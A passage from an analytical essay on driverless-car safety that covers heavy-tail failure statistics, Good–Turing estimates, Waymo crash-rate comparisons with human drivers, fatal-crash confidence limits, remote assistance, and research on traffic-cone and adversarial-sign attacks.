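It is also possible that the update fully fixed the fault Waymo had found and that the later violations had other causes. The January 12 case looks like one of these, since the car moved off because of a person's answer. The danger to a child crossing the road is the same either way, but the distinction matters for judging repair as a method. The same kind of violation can have many causes, so engineers can fix one and the public may still see the violation recur.

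### The heavy tail

School buses are common, so Waymo had plenty of chances to find this problem and check its fix. Koopman's better-known argument, in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), is about failures that a company has never seen. He criticised the plan of driving until something fails, fixing it and driving on. If there are very many kinds of failure, each rare, then fixing the kinds already seen does little to reduce the remaining risk.

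Three imaginary fleets each start out failing once every 10,000 miles, so their crash statistics look identical.

- The first fleet has 10 kinds of failure, and each occurs once in 100,000 miles.
- The second has a mixture. Two kinds occur once in 100,000 miles, 20 kinds once in a million, 200 once in ten million, 2,000 once in 100 million and 20,000 once in a billion. Each of these groups causes a fifth of the failures.
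- The third has 100,000 kinds, and each occurs once in a billion miles.

Suppose engineers perfectly repair every kind of failure as soon as it first occurs. If a kind occurs *r* times per mile on average, the chance that it has not occurred after *N* miles is e^(−*rN*). The share of the original failure rate that remains is the combined rate of the kinds that have not yet occurred, divided by the combined rate of all kinds.

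| Miles driven | 10 common kinds | Mixture | 100,000 very rare kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 37% | 85% | 99.99% |
| 1 million | Under 0.01% | 65% | 99.9% |
| 10 million | Practically 0 | 45% | 99% |
| 100 million | Practically 0 | 25% | 90% |
| 1 billion | Practically 0 | 7% | 37% |

After a million miles, the first fleet's engineers have almost finished. The third fleet's engineers have repaired about 100 failures, nearly all of different kinds, and have removed a thousandth of the risk. In the mixture, which is probably closest to real driving, each tenfold increase in mileage removes about another fifth of the original risk, so each further gain of that size takes ten times as much driving as the last.

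The table also holds only if repairs always work and never cause new faults, and the school-bus case casts doubt on both. Koopman adds that if the bad behaviour was new in the autumn of 2025, different software drove Waymo's earlier miles, and those miles did not predict how the new release would behave around school buses. A fleet may have driven 200 million miles, only a small fraction of them with its current software.

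Koopman argues that a driverless car also needs a way to detect when it faces something new, so that it can stay safe without identifying the thing. He does not conclude that safe driverless cars are impossible.

### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

Failure rates don't distinguish the three fleets, but lists of their failures would. The first fleet's list would repeat the same few kinds of failure, while the third's would have almost no repeats. A method from wartime codebreaking measures that difference. The statistician I. J. Good published it in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953) and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

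The Good–Turing estimate holds that the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is roughly the share of observed failures whose kind has occurred exactly once:

P(new kind) ≈ *n*₁ / *n*

Here *n* is the number of failures so far and *n*₁ is the number of kinds seen once. If the failures could equally well have come in any order, the chance that the latest one is the only one of its kind, and so was new when it happened, is *n*₁ / *n*. The chance that the next failure will be a new kind should be about the same.

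In an invented example, a fleet has 50 failures in a year. Four kinds account for 35 of them: 16 collisions with chains, 9 with debris, 6 with open car doors and 4 with low branches. The other 15 failures are all different. The estimated share of failures that come from kinds not yet seen is therefore 15/50, or 30 percent. If engineers perfectly repair all 19 kinds, about 30 percent of the old failure rate will remain.

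If the repairs prevent only four out of five repeats, the failure rate falls to 44 percent of the original, which is the 30 percent from one-off failures plus a fifth of the other 70 percent. If 45 of the 50 failures had been one-offs, even perfect repairs would leave about 90 percent of the original rate, much as Koopman fears.

The method gives every failure equal weight, so a dented bumper counts as much as a death. Its estimate also depends on how people sort failures into kinds, and rises to 100 percent if the categories are narrow enough. The same difficulty arose in deciding what counts as an edge case.

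Waymo's latest recalls show how much people can disagree about how to sort failures. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles at the end of November 2026 for two faults: entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals.

The lane closures closely resemble the problem behind the June recall. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) describes cars driving past closed ramps into freeway construction sites. The failures involving police signals look like a new kind if the category is "misunderstands a police officer", but like the earlier school bus failures if it is "stops correctly, then sets off too soon".

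The broader category is more useful for prevention. An engineer who saw the school-bus fault as one case of setting off too soon, rather than as only a school-bus problem, might have checked what else could make a waiting car move, including a police officer's raised hand.

Recalls alone do not provide enough data for a Good–Turing estimate. A failure that happens once and harms nobody may never lead to a recall, so the public list leaves out many of the one-time failures the estimate depends on. The companies keep fuller records and could do the calculation themselves.

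### The case for repair

People who expect driverless cars to overcome the long tail can accept the mathematics but dispute its inputs. They can argue that a large fleet encounters rare situations often. If each kind of unusual situation occurs once in ten million miles, a fleet that has driven 200 million miles will have encountered each kind about 20 times on average. Human drivers never get that much experience of rare situations, and they cannot pass on what they learn to thousands of other drivers overnight.

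Simulation can add to this experience. Engineers can replay a recorded event with a faster pedestrian, heavier rain or a truck blocking the view, and can test every new release on past failures before it reaches the road. Newer tools also create new scenes. *Patronus* (Pal, 2026) describes a program that uses a language model to write dangerous scenarios, and an Nvidia system that generates the camera images a car would see as it drives through a simulated world. However, a simulator can reveal a fault only if a person or program creates the situation that triggers it. Waymo's school-bus fault would have shown up only in a test that kept the car waiting until the software classified the car as being in the way.

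The most important reply is that the three imaginary fleets learn too narrowly to be realistic. In the table, each repair fixes only one kind of failure. If each repair in the third fleet also fixed 99 similar kinds that nobody had yet seen, a million miles of driving would remove about 10 percent of the risk instead of 0.1 percent. Rare failures would then be much less of an obstacle, because the car would need only one example from each broad family of failures.

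Driving models that reason in language are attractive because they can easily understand some scenes that are almost absent from their driving data. Their developers start from a network that has already learned from huge amounts of text and images, most of which have nothing to do with driving. Such a model may never have driven behind a truck carrying traffic lights, but it has probably learned enough about trucks and traffic lights to work out that the lights on the truck do not control the junction.

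### Tests on rare scenes

Researchers have begun to test whether these models cope better with rare scenes. In *WOD-E2E* (2025), Waymo's researchers released 4,021 driving clips, about 12 hours of footage, of situations that make up less than 0.03 percent of everyday driving. A model receives the views from eight cameras and a rough route, then plans the car's path for the next five seconds. Human raters have scored several possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10, and the model's score depends on how close its path is to the ones they rated highly.

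*Poutine* (2025), a fairly small vision-language model with three billion parameters, won Waymo's 2025 competition on this dataset with a score of 7.99. On a separate set of clips, an earlier version scored very close to the recorded drives.

That is an impressive result for scenes chosen to be difficult, and it counts against the idea that learned driving fails as soon as a scene is unusual. But an average near 8 could include some very bad paths. The model also only proposes a path, so the test does not show how the car would handle the consequences of following it. Five seconds may also be too short to catch a fault like the one with the school buses, in which the car first behaved correctly and went wrong while it waited.

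Nvidia's Alpamayo models write out a chain of reasoning along with a path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports up to 12 percent better planning accuracy on difficult cases than a similar model that produced only a path. In a test car on real roads, the model responded in 99 milliseconds, fast enough for driving.

Pal's experiment with a later version, Alpamayo 1.5, was much less encouraging about speed. Pal put the ten-billion-parameter model into a simulated car with a conventional planner, which supplied a short list of safe manoeuvres for the model to choose from. On a single consumer graphics card, the model typically took about 11 seconds to produce a path covering only the next 6.4 seconds. At its cruising speed of 8.3 metres per second, the simulated car would travel about 90 metres in that time.

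The hardware explains much of the delay, and Nvidia's result suggests that better hardware can solve it. Pal's other findings depend less on the graphics card. In 36 runs totaling about 33 minutes of driving, the car defaulted to keeping its lane 91 percent of the time. It spent 23 percent of the time waiting for a plan to get it out of a deadlock.

A safety check meant to block risky requests from the model never activated, because other code had already converted the model's answers into approved manoeuvres before the check received them. Perception was perfect in these tests, since the simulator gave the software the exact position of everything. A model that can reason about strange scenes still has to act through ordinary code, and Pal found that the weak points were largely in the connections between components, as they had been in Uber's car.

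A language model could also do the more modest job of noticing that something is odd, which is needed if Koopman's argument is right. Loukas, Bassir and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, using 12 real scenes that had confused self-driving systems or seemed likely to. The scenes included a truck with stop signs printed on its back, a van covered in a picture of cyclists and a police officer directing traffic. An object detector turned each image into phrases, and four language models judged from the phrases whether the scene was normal.

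The models labelled the scenes as anomalies, but their confidence ranged from 5 to 95 percent, often for the same scene. For the officer directing traffic, two models were more than 80 percent confident, and the other two were 10 and 5 percent confident. A car that slowed down only when confidence exceeded 50 percent would have slowed for the officer with only the first two models.

Even the good scores are weak evidence. The researchers gave the object detector a list of phrases to look for, and the list described these very scenes, for example "maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights". On a real road, nobody can list the surprises in advance. The study also gives no results for ordinary scenes, so it doesn't show how often the models would raise a false alarm. A detector that flagged every scene as strange would have scored perfectly on these 12 scenes. The four models are well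 behind those of late 2026.

Newer models perceive and reason much better, but they still sometimes fail at tasks they can do. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues found that the best models could answer nearly all of a set of questions people find easy, but were less reliable across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Most of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. The questions were not about driving, and a car can look at a scene many times as it approaches. But if a system misjudged one stopped school bus in 50, a fleet that met 1,000 of them a week would make 20 mistakes a week.

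## Crash rates against human drivers and what they can prove

The failures described so far are listed without the distance the cars drove. Sixteen collisions with gates and chains would be alarming in one million miles, but much less so in a hundred million. One company now publishes enough data to calculate crash rates, and its cars crash far less often than human drivers do. The cars could still be brittle, because a crash rate mostly reflects common situations.

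### Waymo's figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, nearly 90 percent of them in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Some counts below are calculated from the company's percentages.

| Kind of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
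|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |

The middle column depends on several choices. Waymo's researchers start with state records of crashes reported to the police and keep only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo used, which excludes freeways. They divide the number of crashes by the miles people drove on those roads. Drivers don't report about 32 percent of injury crashes, so the researchers raise the human injury rate to compensate. They also give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

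They also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash in 100 miles. A company's crash reports give the rate of crashed vehicles per mile. An analyst who compared that with human drivers' crashes per mile would make the company look almost twice as bad as it is.

Correcting for unreported crashes has only a modest effect. Without the correction, the human rate falls from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.6, and Waymo's advantage shrinks from 82 percent to 74 percent. Weighting by neighbourhood probably matters more, and a study by outside researchers gives some idea of how much.

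### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, removed trivial crashes from the driverless data instead of estimating how many crashes human drivers fail to report. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22 percent of the 736 crashes in their final sample met that standard, even counting the doubtful ones.

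Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same metropolitan areas was 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent.

Austin was the exception, with 3.60 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.48 for human drivers. But Waymo's figure came from two crashes in 555,000 miles, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.4 and 13 per million miles. That range is too wide to tell whether Waymo's crash rate in Austin was higher or lower than that of human drivers. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark.

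In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers have, while Teoh and colleagues' figures give a reduction of about 76 percent. Most of that gap comes from the benchmarks for human drivers. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and the institute's is 1.27. The institute's benchmark covers Oakland and other surrounding places, and it isn't corrected for unreported crashes. Waymo's is weighted toward the dense streets where its taxis work, so it seems closer to the driving they do. Both methods show Waymo's cars having far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but a fivefold difference between two defensible benchmarks is a good reason not to treat 82 percent as precise.

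The result applies only to Waymo, because no other company published the mileage Teoh and colleagues needed to calculate a rate. They also counted 41 crashes of similar seriousness among Cruise's driverless cars. Cruise's fleet drove a little over five million miles in total, which suggests roughly eight crashes per million miles, or twice the human average in the study. This estimate is crude, and most of Cruise's crashes happened in San Francisco, where its cars may have driven on harder streets than the average driver in the region. Even so, the two fleets seem to have had very different crash records, though they shared some of the same streets.

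### Which crashes the cars avoid

Crash types give some idea of where the advantage comes from. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data, so it could include every company that files federal reports. Jang used a language model to sort the reports into the categories of the national crash survey. Two differences held up under every definition of a reportable crash. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half the share that they do among human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes also made up less than half their share among human drivers in nearly every version of the comparison.

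Those are typically crashes in which a driver misjudges a gap, goes too fast or stops paying attention. Waymo's own figures fit this pattern. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections where human drivers would have had 404, and two single-vehicle injury crashes instead of 72.

In the second comparison, single-vehicle crashes, which include hitting a pole, a gate or a chain, are one of the categories in which Waymo does best. This is some evidence against the idea that strange objects are the cars' main weakness, though the collisions with gates and chains barely affect the figures because they injured nobody.

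Crash rates are also evidence in the dispute over phantom braking, which Cummings inferred from the large share of self-driving crashes that were rear impacts. If self-driving cars often braked for nothing, human drivers should rear-end them more often per mile than they rear-end each other. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were struck from behind 40 percent less often than human drivers' cars. The estimate rests on 13 crashes, and its confidence interval just includes no difference. It also covers only Waymo and leaves out small bumps. Still, it suggests that Waymo's large share of rear impacts comes mainly from having so few crashes of other kinds, such as running into the vehicle ahead, which its cars did 91 percent less often than human drivers did.

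### Deaths and the rule of three

Deadly crashes are too rare for the same treatment. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, shows why. Suppose a fleet drives *n* miles without a fatal crash, and the true chance of one is *p* per mile. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that would still produce a clean record 5 percent of the time satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small.

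So after *n* miles with no deaths, one can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. The rule of three puts the upper limit on their fatal crash rate at 6 per 100 million miles. By the study's counts, human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Waymo's result was therefore compatible with a fatal crash rate nearly three times the human rate. A fleet that matched the human rate would have had a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes over the same distance.

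If Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles with no deaths, the limit would have fallen to 1.1, half the human rate. But they have been in fatal crashes since then. The first was in San Francisco on January 19, 2025, when an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes it as the first fatal crash involving a fully driverless car and says the Waymo was not to blame. The federal crash report, which Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces, gives the Waymo's speed as zero. According to Waymo's account in Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025), a motorcyclist in Tempe that September ran into the back of a Waymo that had slowed for a pedestrian, and another vehicle then hit him and drove off.

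A fair comparison has to count both crashes, even though neither Waymo seems to have done anything wrong, because the human figure of 2.2 also includes blameless drivers. With two fatal crashes instead of none, the 3 in the formula becomes 6.3, and the upper limit rises to 2.3 per 100 million miles, slightly above the human rate. Human drivers would have been expected to have about six fatal crashes over the same distance, so two is encouraging, but it falls just short of the usual standard of proof. A third would weaken the case further, and the press may have missed others. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes a death in Dallas in August 2026, after the period covered here, in which a car knocked a man into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

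Waymo says it has driven too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths. It offers indirect evidence instead, including a simulation of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But because the simulation included only crashes that people had, it left out those that only a machine would have, which are the ones that matter for brittleness.

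In the best-known estimate, from 2016, the research organisation RAND calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. This is the rule of three applied to a national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Live in the Future cites 275 million miles as the distance needed to show a death rate 20 percent lower than that of human drivers, but showing this would take about 344 million miles even with no deaths.

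In 2016, RAND's estimate seemed to show that test driving could never prove safety, because a hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have needed more than twelve years to cover the required distance. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that rate it would cover the distance in roughly 16 months. A harder problem than mileage now is that, as Koopman points out, older software drove most of the miles.

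Zipper (2026) answered the question in his title, *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, with "We Don't Know". He was right about deaths and still is, though narrowly. But on injuries, Waymo's cars are now safer than human drivers in the cities where they currently operate.

### A child in Santa Monica

Another way to compare a self-driving car with a human driver is to model what the human would have done in a particular crash. Waymo did this after one of its cars hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026.

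NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The Waymo, now empty, had just dropped off a passenger at the school at about 8:30 a.m. and turned into a street where five vehicles were queueing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went to the front of it and ran across the road from behind a large SUV. The Waymo was going 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, though a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet before where it hit her. She had minor injuries.

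Waymo says that its car braked as soon as she began to emerge and hit her at under 6 miles an hour, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. The estimate for the human driver comes from a model, which calculates the speed at impact for an imaginary driver in the same place, at the same speed, with a human reaction time.

If both drivers brake at 7 metres per second squared, the two impact speeds imply that the human would have started braking only 0.3 seconds later than the computer. The Waymo needs 3.6 metres to slow from 17 to 6 miles an hour, and the human needs 1.3 metres to slow from 17 to 14. A car travelling at 17 miles an hour covers the 2.3-metre difference in 0.3 seconds.

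Critics object that Waymo's comparison gives both drivers the same starting speed. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Koopman argues that a careful driver would have adapted to the chaos of school drop-off before any emergency arose, or taken another route. He points out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Cummings wants Waymo to release the video, which would show what the girl was doing before she appeared.

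The same arithmetic supports Koopman, because approaching 5 miles an hour slower would have helped the girl more than the computer's faster reaction did. If a human driver had approached at 12 miles an hour, and she had run out at the same distance from the car, the driver would have braked 0.3 seconds later than a computer and hit her at about 2 miles an hour. A Waymo going 12 would have stopped before reaching her.

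That doesn't show that most human drivers would have slowed to 12, and some would have been going faster than 17. Waymo's claim about reactions is plausible, but it doesn't cover the choice of speed. NHTSA is investigating that choice, asking whether the car used appropriate caution with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. The NTSB has not yet named a probable cause.

Crash rates avoid this dispute, since a human driver's habits before an emergency affect the human crash rate as much as reactions do. However, the human average includes drivers who are drunk, speeding or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower crash rate than human drivers have does not by itself make a driverless car "safe". In simulations, Waymo uses a benchmark for an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger, but the crash rate of such drivers can't be calculated because nobody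 knows how many miles they cover.

### Chosen roads, company data and empty cars

Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo replies that the human benchmark comes from the same counties and kinds of road. Snow, for example, is almost absent from both sets of data. The match is imperfect because Waymo can suspend service before a storm while people keep driving, and because the data don't allow an adjustment for time of day.

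Weather can't explain much of the gap, though. In the institute's study, only about 5 percent of the human crashes and 3 percent of Waymo's happened on wet roads. Even if Waymo had never driven in the rain, its advantage in the dry would have been about as large. The objection is stronger against predictions. In a second paper, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Jang considers how an insurer should set a price when driverless cars enter a new city. More than 90 percent of the miles in that analysis came from three metropolitan areas, and every software release could change the risk. Each city's own record had a weight of only 12 to 46 percent in the model's estimate, and the rest came from the other cities.

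Waymo also supplies much of the data. Federal rules require it to report crashes, and hiding one that injured somebody would be difficult and risky. But it reports its mileage voluntarily and writes the descriptions that outsiders rely on. Jang tested how misleading those descriptions can be. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle. The language model, given only the companies' descriptions, classified seven of the 26 crashes the same way. Federal data named a police agency for some crashes, and the model classified 47 percent of those as not worth reporting to the police, nearly always because the description didn't mention the police.

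Teoh and colleagues relied on the same kind of description, so they may have missed some serious crashes or some in which the Waymo was at fault. But they treated every crash in which an airbag deployed as reportable, whatever the description said. Waymo's advantage would disappear only if they had missed about 140 crashes in addition to the 64 they counted.

Insurance claims are a check that does not depend on these descriptions. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo found 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers over 25 million miles. The reductions were almost as large, at 86 and 90 percent, against human-driven cars only a few years old, which have better safety equipment than the average car.

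A more serious complication is that a driverless taxi often has nobody in it to hurt. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected that 45 percent of Waymo's reported crashes involved no passengers (Hawkins, 2026, *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*). Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42 percent of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo answers that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes are also down by 82 percent. So the cars do have fewer hard collisions, but the injury figures overstate how much safer a passenger would be.

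### Help from people elsewhere

Waymo's crash rate also depends partly on its remote assistants, and the company says their help is part of why it has been able to expand safely. After the Santa Monica crash, an assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Waymo cites an outside audit of its remote assistance and maintains that the cars are still autonomous, but it gives no figure for how often the cars signal for help.

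In February 2026, a Waymo executive told a US Senate hearing that some of the company's remote assistants work in the Philippines. Senator Edward Markey then opened an inquiry into how driverless-car companies use remote staff. Waymo told him that about 70 assistants were on duty at any one time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars.

One person for every 43 cars is enough if the cars need help at different times. On December 20, 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the company said its cars got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes asked an assistant to confirm, and so many asked at once that requests piled up. Cars waiting for an answer blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended service.

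Dark traffic lights are a familiar problem, and there is a rule for handling them. But it was unusual for hundreds of cars to meet them on the same evening, and there were too few remote staff to help. A crash rate from normal days, when help arrives within seconds, could not have predicted this. The same limit applies to any machine that depends on remote staff and might lose its connection to them.

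### Safer on average and still brittle

A crash rate is an average, weighted by how often each kind of situation occurs. So a machine can have an excellent average and still do badly in situations that are rare where it operates. The invented numbers below show crashes over a fixed distance, first in a familiar city and then in a place where unusual situations are ten times as common.

| | Ordinary situations | Unusual situations | Total |
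|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, familiar city | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Machine, familiar city | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| Human drivers, stranger place | 90 | 100 | 190 |
| Machine, stranger place | 5 | 300 | 305 |

In the familiar city the machine has 65 percent fewer crashes than people, even though it is three times as likely as they are to crash when something unusual happens. In the stranger place the same machine has 60 percent more crashes than people.

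Waymo denies that its cars are brittle in this way, arguing that their crash rate would not be so low if they could not handle many of the challenging situations that people face. The argument holds for challenging situations that are common. A fleet that drives millions of miles a week will often meet a child running out from behind a parked car, and a weakness there would show up in the crash rate. Flooded roads and pickups towed backwards are too rare for the rate to show how well the cars handle them. Failures that cause no crash, such as driving past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, do not affect the rate at all.

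The record rules out the more extreme versions of brittleness. City streets are full of small surprises, and a car that failed at every departure from its training data could not go 1.5 million miles between injury crashes. Waymo has also moved into new cities without losing its lead over human drivers. Its reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65 percent in Los Angeles to 90 percent in San Francisco. These are all large, warm American cities that the company chose and prepared for, so the results are better evidence about small changes of setting than about large ones.

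### How investigators' choices skew the picture

Federal investigators usually look into a crash because someone was hurt or the car did something strange, so their reports are a poor sample of what driverless cars normally do. Teoh and colleagues make this point about the Uber and Cruise crashes, which helped end both companies' programmes but may not be representative.

Their own sample is much more ordinary. They judged that the Waymo was not the main contributor in 54 of Waymo's 64 crashes, and in 28 it was standing still beforehand. In the typical serious crash involving a Waymo, a person drives into it. Crash reports also don't cover the 841 injury crashes that Waymo estimates its cars avoided.

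Selection can also hide faults. Investigators may never examine a fault that happens to hurt nobody, as when Uber's operators took over for jaywalkers before the Tempe crash. Waymo's comparison leaves out any crash in which nothing touched the Waymo, so it would not count a crash between two other cars that were avoiding a Waymo that had stopped suddenly. Police records also leave out human drivers whose cars weren't touched, which keeps the comparison fair but hides this kind of harm on both sides.

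One well-documented crash, however investigators chose it, is enough to prove that a machine can discard its data on a pedestrian's movement. But even a hundred such reports would not show how often machines do this, or whether learned components cause more harm than written rules. The fault counts from earlier cases, which included more faults in written rules than in learned components, have the same limitation.

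The crash rates have their own selection problem. Waymo still operates driverless cars and publishes its mileage, while Uber gave up its programme and Cruise closed. An analyst who takes Waymo's rate as the rate for driverless cars in general therefore leaves out the two companies whose failures are best documented.

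## When someone causes the unusual input on purpose

On ordinary roads, weather, traffic and other people's mistakes produce unusual inputs more or less by chance. But someone who wants a machine to fail can produce one deliberately, and then the input's rarity no longer protects the machine.

### From average risk to worst-case risk

The average harm a machine does per encounter is a sum over situations:

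R = Σ *p*ᵢ*h*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of situation *i*, and *h*ᵢ is the average harm the machine does in it. Now suppose an opponent controls a share *a* of the encounters and always picks the situation that the machine handles worst. The average becomes

R = (1 − *a*) Σ *p*ᵢ*h*ᵢ + *a* max *h*ᵢ

The second term does not depend on how rare the worst situation is.

In an invented example, a machine has two faults. It meets the trigger for the common fault once in 10,000 encounters and fails 10% of those times. It meets the trigger for the rare fault once in a million encounters but fails 90% of those times. At these rates, engineers with limited time should repair the common fault first. The table shows failures per million encounters, with and without an opponent who stages the rare trigger 1,000 times.

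| | Chance alone | With the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 10.9 | 910.9 |
| After the repair | 0.9 | 900.9 |

The opponent raises the number of failures to more than 80 times the original by interfering with one encounter in a thousand. The repair removes 92 percent of failures when unusual inputs occur only by chance, but about 1 percent when the opponent interferes.

The long tail of rare failures also matters more when there is an opponent. Of the three imaginary fleets with identical crash rates, the one with 100,000 very rare kinds of failure would still have about 37,000 of them after a billion miles of driving with perfect repairs. Each adds almost nothing to the crash rate, but an opponent would need to find only one to cause a crash on purpose.

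This assumes that the opponent can find the worst situation and create it. Nobody can stage a flood on demand, and an opponent who tested at random would need about a million encounters to find the rare fault once. An opponent with a copy of the software could instead use a program to search for it. Real opponents fall between random testing and the worst case, depending on their access, their budget and how fast the engineers respond.

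### Traffic cones

In the summer of 2023, an anonymous San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel began immobilizing Cruise and Waymo driverless cars without any software, by putting orange traffic cones on their bonnets. According to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*, the car would flash its lights and stay where it was until someone removed the cone. The group did this dozens of times, checking first that nobody was inside. It objected to companies using the city as a testing ground, and California regulators were about to vote on letting both companies carry passengers at all hours. Mission Local followed four members on bicycles one Saturday night as they targeted three cars in little more than an hour.

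Neither company explained why a cone disabled its cars. The cone may have blocked a sensor, or the software may have treated it like any other cone, as a sign not to drive there. Ziwen Wan, who studied open-source driving software at the University of California, Irvine, said that developers make self-driving cars as conservative as possible because a safety violation is so serious. If the cars stopped out of caution, their perception was probably working, and the protesters exploited a sensible rule.

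Three years later, traffic cones can still trap a driverless car. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that Waymo started service in Denver in September 2026, and that by early December police suspected one man of about 30 attacks on its cars there. He pulls his Toyota in front of a Waymo, sets out cones to trap it and throws eggs at it. Tangermann (2026) explains in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* that the software treats cones as marking areas it must not enter. A human driver could get out and move them. Waymo put its total cost at roughly $2,000, and the district attorney's office said it did not believe a crime had been committed, because there was no damage.

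Waymo probably could not fix this without creating a worse problem. A car that ignored cones would endanger road workers, and Waymo's cars have already had trouble with construction zones. The right response to a cone depends on why it is there, but a hostile person's cone looks the same as a road crew's. More sensors would not help, because the cone is real and they would correctly detect it.

The cones caused little harm because they made the cars stop, which is usually the safer way to fail. Stopping is less safe with a passenger on board. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes an attack by vandals that left a passenger helpless inside a Waymo.

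### Altered signs

Researchers have mostly studied a subtler attack, the adversarial example, which is an input that someone has altered to make a neural network misread it, often in a way that would not fool a person. Around 2017, academics began printing adversarial patterns and putting them on traffic signs. *Rogue Signs* (2018) described altering harmless signs and logos so that a research model classified them as traffic signs. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving.

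These experiments made altered signs a standard illustration of brittleness, but most of them measured only how often a network misread individual images. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether altered stop signs would make a car run them. They printed full-size altered signs, filmed them from a roadside approach at distances of 4 to 45 metres, and measured how often four object detectors found them. They then fed those detection rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and control software, and ran it ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 miles an hour. The most effective attack had a success rate of 71 percent against its detector, but none of the attacks made the car run a stop sign.

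The 71 percent means very little, because the same detector missed the unaltered sign 66 percent of the time in the study. The attack added only about five percentage points. Both figures are averages over all distances, and beyond 20 metres the detector never found an ordinary stop sign either.

The other attacks mostly worked at the wrong distance. A car going 30 miles an hour needs about 15 metres to stop, so the attack has to succeed before the car gets that close. The detector missed one altered sign most of the time beyond 20 metres, but between 15 and 20 metres it found the sign in 90 percent of frames, which was enough for the software to start tracking the sign and brake.

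When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to work at the distances where the car has to decide, violations rose by around 70 percentage points. The earlier attacks had failed partly because their designers had not considered how a car brakes. An opponent can correct that mistake, so the earlier failures do not prove that driving systems are immune.

Commercial cars have proved harder to fool than research models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of attack and car function, 28 failed and two worked every time. The overall success rate was under 7 percent, compared with an average of about 52 percent in the original papers. This low average is not very reassuring, because an opponent who knows which two combinations work will use those.

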